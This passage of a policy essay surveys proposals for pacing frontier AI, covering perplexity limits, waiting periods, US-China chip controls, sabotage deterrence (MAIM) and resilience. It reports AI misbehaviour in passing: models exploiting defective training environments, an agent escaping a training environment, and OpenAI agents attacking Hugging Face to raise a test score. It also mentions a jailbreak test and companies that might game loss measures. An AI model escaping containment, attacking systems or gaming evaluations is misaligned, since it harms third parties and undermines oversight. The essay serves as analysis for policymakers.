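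Suppose a model gave probabilities of 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4 to the next three tokens in a text, "sat", "on" and "the". The product of these probabilities is 1/64, and its cube root, 1/4, is their geometric mean. Perplexity is the inverse of this mean, so it is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each of the three tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

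Developers usually report the natural logarithm of this number, which they call the loss. For a text of N tokens to which the model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

The two models in the example have losses of about 1.39 and 0.69. Both measures rank models in the same order, so a limit could use either.

Predicting text well takes more than a knowledge of grammar. A model that can do arithmetic will predict the last line of a worked calculation better than one that cannot. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on compute does not capture. Cotra, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), called perplexity a natural measure to track and to set limits on.

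Pachocki published OpenAI's losses for models going back to GPT-3.5. He suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published a similar proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They still consider it imperative to build smarter AI, but would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future. They want limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one.

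They would tie the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they gave no figure for it and did not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of setting no limits at all. That is a fair description of what it would forbid today, but the principle could still become a real restriction if the companies agreed on a figure and someone outside them could check it.

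### Kaplan's objections to perplexity

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the losses of the company's own models and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but named three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

One is that loss captures only pretraining. It does not register what a model learns afterwards in reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the losses of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Faisal gives the figures:

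| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but permitted the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to indicate the least a model can do but does not show the most.

Another drawback is that a company could cheat without giving up much. It could adjust its training so that its loss looked worse while the resulting model was just as strong. Companies can also manipulate scores on a capability index, but Kaplan says they have to give up more to do so.

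The remaining drawback is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. If a training environment scores a practice task incorrectly, the model can learn to exploit the error. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, Anthropic uses thousands of these environments and has evidence that defective ones contributed to some recent incidents.

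OpenAI's history supports the first objection. Mowshowitz observes that pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed most of the company's progress in that time. But the loss has fallen sharply since GPT-5.3, so the same kind of limit would restrict much more now.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much a fixed limit on perplexity would slow progress. Among reasoning models with public weights, capability scores rose 52 percent as fast for models of equal perplexity as they did at the frontier, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the result held for the leading companies, such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially since a limit would push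 companies to put more effort into methods it didn't restrict.

Losses reported by different companies are also hard to compare. Each company measures loss on its own data and may divide text into tokens differently, so the same model can receive different scores. Regulators would need a common test on text that no developer had used in training.

Kaplan considers the measure far better than total training compute, but he would combine it with others. Pachocki had also proposed this, so the two disagree less than they may appear to. Kaplan would add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could check the results for models that the public cannot use.

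In September, Anthropic published some related figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They cover how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Such figures are useful only if outsiders can verify them. METR had planned to check how the company divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment.

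### Slowing down only after a threshold

Companies could also prepare to slow down without doing so yet. IFP finds good evidence that AI is taking over more AI research, but less evidence on how far this will accelerate capabilities or how dangerous the result would be. It therefore proposes conditional pacing, in which experts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research were likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. If companies crossed that threshold, the government would give them incentives to move compute and staff to other work.

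Some of those resources could go to running existing models for customers and developing new applications. Others could go to making AI safer or preparing society for its effects, for example through better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Total spending on AI would not have to fall. IFP notes that capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today.

A waiting period, by contrast, would apply to each significantly more capable model as soon as the law took effect. IFP's approach would be less of a burden if the danger turns out to be small. It may also be easier for opponents to agree on, since some of them disagree mainly about whether automation will ever speed up progress that much, and they could accept a rule that applies only if it does.

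A threshold rule works only if people recognise in time that a developer has passed the threshold. METR thought Anthropic might have passed its early warning threshold for accelerated research months before the company's announcement in November. A rule that takes effect after months of argument would be of little use if capabilities doubled in that time.

IFP makes 23 recommendations for how the government should prepare now. Under these, Congress would require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, and would give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year. The centre and industry would jointly develop ways to verify limits, which is close to what the July signatories requested. IFP also hopes careful preparation will prevent a hasty response, such as a broad ban on new data centres, after a future accident.

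### Does slowing down buy enough time?

Lifland's main objection is that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He considers waiting periods promising but too short, and has estimated their effect.

A 60- to 90-day waiting period that began in January 2027 and covered every improvement in the models would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. With Anthropic's 14-day period, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. All these figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

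The delays are short because researchers can keep working with older models. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a critical level of capability. At 14 days per generation, the total delay would be 12 weeks. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows down slightly when he ought to stop.

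If Lifland's estimates are roughly right, the waiting period Amodei wants in law would provide a few months at most, far less than the extra year or two he hoped for. The rest would have to come from a longer waiting period, the power to block dangerous models, or an agreement with China. Lifland would also cap the compute that companies may use for AI research, which he prefers to requiring each new model to pass a safety threshold.

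A waiting period could have benefits that the figures do not measure. Two months spent examining a model before it helps to build the next one may prevent a fault from spreading, even if superintelligence arrives only slightly later. Lifland himself sees some value in practising the technique. A two-month delay, unlike one of several years, would also fit within an American lead of about seven months, so the United States could adopt the rule without first reaching agreement with China.

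### Should companies slow down first?

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that companies that want to slow down are free to do so, and should do it before asking for rules. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of seeking regulation for its own advantage. A company would be easier to believe if it first accepted the burdens of its own proposals.

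Recent events partly support this objection. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment, though it had no legal duty to do so. Anthropic chose a 14-day waiting period, though it could adopt a 60-day one at any time. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement, according to Parekh, so investors apparently did not expect the step to cost much.

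However, a company that slows down alone limits only its own models. OpenAI says its September pause set it back against competitors, and argues that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. If a careful developer loses its lead to a careless one, the overall risk may rise. Competition law also restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Amodei says that some of the most useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

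Sacks's objection is therefore a good reason to expect more from the companies now, since voluntary action can show that a waiting period is practical and what companies give up by waiting. But it is a poor reason to do without rules, because voluntary action cannot bind a competitor that declines to take part.

### What is binding today

Congress has not enacted Amodei's five principles. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but that commitment is voluntary, as is its 14-day waiting period. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September, encourages similar steps across the industry but is also voluntary. No company has announced a perplexity limit that it will not cross.

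Existing law covers a small part of the programme. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report certain serious incidents. Companies can also be sued for harm caused by their negligence. Neither SB 53 nor negligence law limits how fast a company may improve its models or how it may use them in its own research.

The United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes, but the hotline does not limit what either country may build.

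## The case for keeping a lead and putting pressure on rivals

A developer that waits two months before using a new model gives its rivals two months to catch up, and no agreement between the United States and China prevents this. The third camp concludes that a country can safely hold back only if it is ahead. Its members want the United States to lengthen its lead by denying China the hardware for frontier AI. The United States could then use the extra time for safety work and the lead as leverage in negotiations.

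The historian Hal Brands takes a mild version of this view in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*, arguing that if the United States is thinking of slowing frontier AI development, it must also make sure that China shows the same restraint. Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, would apply pressure before any deal. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argued in May 2026 that China will refuse real limits as long as it believes it can catch up.

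McGuire notes that at the two governments' only previous dialogue on AI safety, in 2024, the United States sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. He adds that Chinese military strategists see arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages. Washington and Moscow reached their first nuclear agreements only after the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both, and China's leaders have had no such scare over AI. McGuire does not want to wait for an AI disaster to frighten them, so he would widen the American lead until they saw limits on American AI as a gain for their own security.

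This explains why a weaker China might want a deal. It is less clear why the United States would still offer one if it had a two-year lead, since McGuire accepts that China would then have little to bargain with.

### Anthropic's case for a lead of one to two years

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, compares two possible futures. In one, the United States has tightened its controls and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, Chinese models are at most a few months behind.

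Anthropic gives two main reasons for preferring the first. The political reason is that repression has always required large numbers of human enforcers, and an authoritarian government with powerful AI might no longer need them. The second reason, which bears directly on loss of control, is that in a neck-and-neck race companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

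The paper also argues that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by 2025. In a US government test that used a common trick for getting around a model's restrictions, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. That test measured resistance to misuse, so it does not show that Chinese developers are more likely to lose control of their systems.

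Anthropic holds this view and also supports pacing. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of American technology controls, connects the two positions by arguing that if AI that builds its own successors is dangerous enough to justify speed limits, the United States can accept those limits only if China slows down too.

Both policies would use time from the same lead. The waiting period Amodei proposes would take a few months, well within a lead of 12 to 24 months. The extra year or two he hopes to gain for alignment research could use up the whole lead. In Anthropic's optimistic scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028, but the paper does not specify how much of it developers should give up for safety.

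### How the chip controls work

Export controls on chips limit what Chinese developers can buy now, and controls on chipmaking equipment limit what Chinese factories can produce later. According to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, the Biden administration set a fixed threshold for chip performance and gradually lowered it while tightening the restrictions on equipment.

The equipment matters because China cannot yet replace it. Chinese factories lack ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines and cannot make enough of the special memory that AI chips need. Anthropic also wants tighter limits on an older generation of machines and on the foreign engineers who service them.

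Anthropic expects an advantage in compute to grow over time. Researchers discover better methods by running experiments, which take compute, so the country with more chips should also improve its methods faster. Automated AI research would strengthen this effect, since the AI systems doing the research would also run on chips.

Some Chinese developers have got round the controls by using smuggled chips. Others rent American chips in data centres outside China, which was legal because US law covered chip sales but not remote access. Anthropic cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their leading models this way in Southeast Asia. Developers also use distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models.

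American policy has also changed direction several times. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume selling some AI chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue (Bauerle Danzman 2026, *A Strategy of Extraction*). In December it approved sales of the more powerful H200 to China in return for 25 percent.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), tightened the rules again to restrict remote access to advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sellers now need a licence to supply these chips to data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. They also need a licence to ship the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American buyers.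 The rule took effect on 19 November, so its results are not yet known.

### Has the gap widened?

The gap in chip production is very large and appears to be growing. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. But Chinese developers can use far more computing power than Chinese factories supply, because they also buy, rent and smuggle American chips.

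Rhodium Group estimated the ratio of US compute to the compute Chinese companies could use under two policies. In the first, the US government lets Chinese customers rent American chips through American cloud companies. In the second, it enforces strict controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
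|---|---|---|---|
| Rental through American companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

In the second scenario, the gap in 2027 would be about sixfold without the stricter measures, so strict enforcement would roughly double it. By 2030 the result depends mainly on China's factories. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely policy lies between the two, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree.

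The gap between models is much smaller. McGuire puts it at eight months, close to Finke's estimate of seven, and believes strict controls could extend it to 18 or 24. Some increase seems plausible from a rough calculation. If methods improve threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues used, twice as much compute is worth about seven and a half months of better methods, so doubling the compute gap might extend the lead to about 15 months.

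But by the same calculation, a sixfold gap should already give the United States a lead of about 20 months, and the actual lead is less than half that. Total compute is only a crude guide to how much goes into one model, and Chinese companies also narrow the gap through skilled research and distillation. To reach the upper end of McGuire's range, the United States would probably have to stop much of the distillation as well as restrict chips.

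The evidence suggests that the export controls have helped keep China short of compute, as executives at Chinese AI companies complain, but have not produced a comparable lead in models. Nobody can observe how close Chinese models would be without the controls.

The copying also weakens the argument that the United States must secure a longer lead before it slows down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues point out in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. A pause would still shorten the American lead, but perhaps by less time than the pause lasted.

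### Threatening trade to win a mutual deal

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, would instead use economic pressure to secure a pacing deal with China. They argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should offer a mutual one and be prepared to throttle trade if China refuses.

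China would have a reason to accept if it expected to lose more from reduced trade than from slower AI development. A mutual deal would also limit the country it is trying to catch. McGuire's approach gives China less reason to agree, because he would keep export controls out of the talks. China could then make concessions on safety and still get no relief from the controls.

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) proposed that the United States and China jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. Their later proposal still aims for a shared arrangement but adds a penalty for refusing it.

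The threat works only if China believes it, and China has recent reasons to doubt it. During 2025 the two countries rapidly escalated restrictions on trade and technology, then negotiated to remove them. By the end of the year the Trump administration was holding back new export controls and sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting the truce, according to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026). The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) also attributes the looser chip controls to American fear of trade disruption. But Washington will sometimes act anyway, as it did when it issued the November 2026 rule days before President Trump left to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

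For the threat to work, China would also have to trust the United States to stop restricting trade if China slowed its developers. If the restrictions continued, China would have given up progress for nothing. Washington has changed its chip policy repeatedly since 2025, which makes such a promise harder to believe.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also assume that a rival will not accept a large disadvantage, but they expect it to respond with force. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each state would threaten to sabotage any rival's AI project that seemed likely to give that rival unilateral dominance.

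Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that a state that alone possessed superintelligence might develop weapons that overcame its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Its rivals could not rely on promises of good behaviour and would also suffer if it lost control of the system, so they would have strong reasons to attack the project before it succeeded.

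States would also have the means to sabotage a rival's AI project. Frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few vulnerable companies. A state would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. It would mainly try to deter full recursive self-improvement, which Hendrycks and Khoja call an "intelligence recursion".

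MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither nuclear power will attack because the other would destroy it in return. But nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it is finished. MAIM can therefore work even if the victim never learns who stopped the project.

The threat applies to every country, including the United States. An American company that began full recursive self-improvement with a two-year lead would be the most obvious target. MAIM therefore fits poorly with Anthropic's plan, because China would have more reason to sabotage the American lead as it became larger and more valuable.

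### Would the threat deter anyone?

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state loses its project whether it gives up voluntarily or suffers an attack, so it may as well try. Suppose success is worth V to the state, sabotage stops the project with probability p, and a successful attack costs the state a further C. Compared with stopping voluntarily, continuing pays when:

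(1 − p)V > pC

If sabotage destroys only the project, C is zero and the state can expect to gain by continuing unless sabotage is certain to work. If sabotage works nine times out of ten, C must be at least a ninth of V to deter the state. That requires a lot of additional damage if V is the value of lasting dominance over every rival, though a government that feared losing control of its own AI would value success less.

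Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even if it failed to stop the project. The state would have to spend money and time protecting its data centres, which would slow its research. Rivals could also direct their threats at the riskiest methods to push the state towards safer ones. This is a reasonable argument that threats would delay the project, but a weaker argument that they would provide lasting deterrence.

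The scheme also assumes that each side can see what the other is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that this is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Satellites can find a large data centre, but an intelligence service would also need to know whether the AI systems inside had taken over the research. Even METR, working inside Anthropic, could not say precisely how much AI had accelerated the company's work, and a foreign service would have to make a harder judgement with less evidence.

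In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis adds that states may have no clear line to enforce, and that sabotage may not set a project back far enough. Abecassis also warns that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, and that states could choose an earlier line. They also think some ambiguity is useful, because a rival unsure exactly where the line is may stay well away from it.

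In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether one country could gain a decisive advantage when the United States and China are only months apart. If they are right, states have less reason to attack. But recursive self-improvement might turn a lead of months into a much larger one, and governments might act on fear of this without knowing whether the fear was justified.

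### Do controls speed up China's own chip industry?

The most common objection to export controls is that they give China a reason to make its own chips. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says the October 2022 controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that selling chips to China would keep its developers dependent on American technology.

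Anthropic replies that China began its main chip-industry programmes years before the controls, and that its factories remain far behind despite heavy state investment. China has also pursued self-reliance when it could buy American chips. After the United States approved the sale of more powerful chips to China in December 2025, Chinese authorities reportedly planned to limit purchases of some of them and exclude them from domestic subsidies, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). Selling chips is therefore unlikely to keep China dependent for long.

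The controls may still have made the Chinese effort more urgent, which could shrink the American lead. Rhodium Group estimates that if China's production grows quickly, even strict controls would leave the United States with only five times as much compute as China in 2030, down from twelve times in 2027. Strict controls still leave a wider gap than rental does in both cases. They are better suited to gaining a few years than to keeping China behind indefinitely.

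### Does racing increase the danger?

Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's argument for a lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI that powerful. If the United States lost control of the system, having built it first would not protect the country.

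Anthropic answers that a large lead reduces the pressure to cut corners. That is plausible for competition between countries, but American companies also compete with each other. A two-year lead over China would not make it easier for OpenAI to wait while Anthropic or Google continued. The lead would help safety only if the companies agreed to slow down together or the government required them to.

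IFP recommends tighter controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and distillation, and stronger protection of model weights, to give the United States more time to manage automated research. It also wants Washington to prepare guidelines and verification measures with China. This is more likely to reduce the risk than a lead alone because it includes preparations for using the extra time.

Another answer to the objection is MAIM, a form of mutual deterrence. In a race, each country tries to speed up while slowing its rival. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that mutual deterrence would slow both. But it would rely on threats to attack data centres, which creates another danger.

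### Could sabotage start a war?

A government might bomb a data centre on the basis of faulty intelligence, or mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of something larger. Better defences could increase these risks. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that these risks exist but attribute them to the pursuit of superintelligence itself. They argue that states would consider sabotage even if no one had proposed MAIM, and that agreed warnings and gradual steps would make states' reactions more predictable. They also advise states not to harden their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

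Their reply shows that the danger would remain if MAIM were abandoned, but not that threats of sabotage would reduce it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists cases in which states sabotaged nuclear programmes: the Allies in Nazi Germany, the United States and Israel in Iran, and the United States in North Korea. None of the targets could respond with a large nuclear arsenal, and the Allies were already at war with Germany. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. These cases are weak evidence about what would happen if the United States and China attacked each other's data centres.

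### How much verification pressure needs

Pressure needs less verification than a treaty because a state can apply it without its rival's consent. The United States can deny a license to export chips to China without inspecting anything there. A basic form of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) also needs no treaty, since each state would rely on its own spies, satellites and hackers.

But the United States still has to know where its chips go and who uses them. The remote-access rule works only if data centres in other countries can identify customers with a Chinese parent company. IFP recommends that BIS track sales of American chips and that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor compute abroad without permission.

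Sabotage requires more knowledge, because a mistake could start a conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja say that more stable forms of MAIM would include verification, such as checks on chip locations and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. They hope that fear of sabotage would persuade states to accept such checks.

The kind of mutual slowdown Goldstein and Salib want would require the most verification. Washington would need evidence that Chinese developers had slowed before it lifted the threat to trade, and China would need the same evidence about American companies. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment suggest that American companies would be very reluctant to show such material to Chinese inspectors.

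## The case for adapting to AI instead of restricting its development

A halt, a speed limit and export controls would all change how fast developers build more capable AI. The fourth camp would mostly leave development alone. Its members want governments to punish people who do harm with AI and to strengthen likely targets of attack, whether the attacker is human or not.

The best-known case for this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They argue that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*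 (2025), they explain that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

### Why deployment is slower than invention

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing a method, such as the large language model, from building products on it and from people deciding to use those products. Each step takes time. A model may read X-rays well in a test, but a company still has to build a product around it, regulators have to approve the product, and hospitals have to retrain staff. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, which would give institutions time to adapt.

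Even simple habits can be slow to change. Narayanan, quoted by O'Reilly, cites figures from OpenAI's Sam Altman on reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's free users and 7 percent of its paying users had been using them on a given day.

This premise supports a forecast about jobs better than one about attacks. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. Their case about attacks depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares.

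### Keeping control where people use AI

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people and organisations will keep control of advanced AI, and that supervising it will become a growing part of many jobs. In that future, a capable system would be dangerous mainly if someone connected it to something important, such as a bank's payment system, without adequate safeguards.

Engineers already have many safeguards that don't require anyone to understand a model's weights or give it perfect goals. They can audit a system's actions, build fail-safes that shut equipment down when something goes wrong, and give a program only the access its task requires (the principle of least privilege).

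### Objections to central restrictions

Kapoor and Narayanan argue mainly against nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading by controlling who can build or obtain powerful models. They call it brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made models much cheaper to train could defeat it, and a society that had relied on it would have few other defences.

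Nuclear controls have required decades of diplomacy, and sometimes military confrontation, even though nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI has no such ingredient, and that advanced chips come closest. Kapoor and Narayanan add that rival states can match frontier capabilities within months. Anyone can download open-weight models, which they estimate are at most a few months behind the frontier.

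They expect governments to respond to these leaks with ever stricter controls, such as licences for new models, bans on open weights and limits on what researchers may publish. This prediction is realistic, since MIRI's draft treaty would ban some research and teaching. However, the estimate of a few months is for catching up with a model that already exists. If the leading countries all stopped, followers would have no newer model to copy, so the argument is weaker against a joint halt than against one country's attempt to keep AI to itself.

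Another objection is that central control concentrates power. Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about a rogue superintelligence than about terrorists, authoritarian politics and companies whose use of AI increases inequality. They would often respond by making powerful AI more widely available, so that a few companies or governments do not hold all of it.

They also cite cases in which governments overreacted to earlier technologies. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

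Kapoor and Narayanan accept that strict measures are sometimes justified, but they require stronger justification for measures that take effect before any harm has occurred, bypass normal lawmaking, or burden people not directly responsible for the harm. The last concern is a good objection to restricting developers because criminals might misuse their models, but a poor one when the danger is loss of control, since a developer whose agents attack another company is directly responsible for the attack.

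Unverifiable rules can also put honest developers at a disadvantage, since a developer that keeps a promise to slow down falls behind one that secretly breaks it. A rule can even hinder defenders while leaving attackers unrestricted, and something similar happened to Hugging Face, the victim of the July 2026 attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff tried to analyse the intrusion with commercial frontier models. The providers' safeguards blocked them because the models could not distinguish a defender studying malicious code from an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own servers.

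Meanwhile, OpenAI was running the attacking agents under reduced safeguards. The case is a good reason to give verified defenders better access to powerful models and to keep some open models available. It doesn't justify rejecting all limits, since stricter ones on OpenAI's internal tests might have prevented the attack.

### What resilience means in practice

Resilience is a system's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer it to restrictions because it works against threats from American models, Chinese models and sources other than AI.

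**Cyber defence.** Programs called fuzzers find flaws in software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. They have been better than people at this for years, and anyone can download them. Fuzzers helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had deeper access to their own systems and could test them first. Kapoor and Narayanan want to repeat this with AI by having friendly testers use it to attack the computer systems of schools, hospitals and small government agencies, so that staff can repair the flaws.

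They admit that earlier transitions were painful. When the first internet worms appeared, attackers had the advantage for a while, and fifteen-year-olds could take down major shopping sites. Companies have begun to organise against the new threat. In July 2026 Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, in which more than 40 organisations promised to share open tools for protecting software and agents, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. One reason for the alliance was frustration that Hugging Face had failed to get help from American models.

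An AI model might explain how to make a dangerous virus, but the person asking would still need materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. Companies that make synthetic genetic material can screen each order for dangerous sequences before filling it. This screening works equally well whether the customer learned the design from an AI model or a textbook.

Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that what agents did in July could have had much worse results in a hospital or a power grid. A grid operator that uses AI to forecast demand could let it read the sensors but not operate the switches. Separate equipment could disconnect an overloaded line automatically, and staff could practise running the grid by hand. These precautions would limit the damage from the operator's own AI, an intruding agent or a human hacker.

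This work has supporters outside the debate over AI as a normal technology. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) calls for resilience and risk management to be core elements of a competitive national AI strategy.

But governments have done little to build resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the number of people who have to cooperate. Congress has to provide money, agencies have to work together, and thousands of local organisations have to act on the agencies' advice, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with an order. Resilience therefore needs political will, as a treaty does. It has the advantage that partial success is useful, since a hospital that repairs its software is safer even if no other hospital does.

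### Existing law and liability

Governments can also punish people and companies for the harm they cause with AI. Negligence law gives developers a reason to be careful without requiring officials to predict which models will be dangerous. Someone who opposes restricting development can still support new laws on present harms such as deepfakes, according to a review in the legal journal Jotwell.

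A court can act only if someone knows who caused the harm. Hugging Face reported the July intrusion to the police before it knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive has since called for consequences for such attacks and for mandatory public reporting, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks* (2026). The same report describes him as ambivalent about a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security slow or shut down a model during a loss of control.

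Reporting would make liability work better for incidents of the size seen so far, but liability is much less useful against a catastrophe. A company cannot pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns, and no court could compensate people for a permanent loss of control. The threat of a lawsuit also influences only the developer, because an agent that attacks a server to improve its test score has no money to lose.

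### The Trump administration's position

The US administration shares this camp's dislike of regulation, but its main reason is competition with China. In early September 2026, a White House official said Washington would press the other G20 countries not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Later that month, President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI, "wins". Sinha (2026) called this the most blatant version of the race argument in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*.

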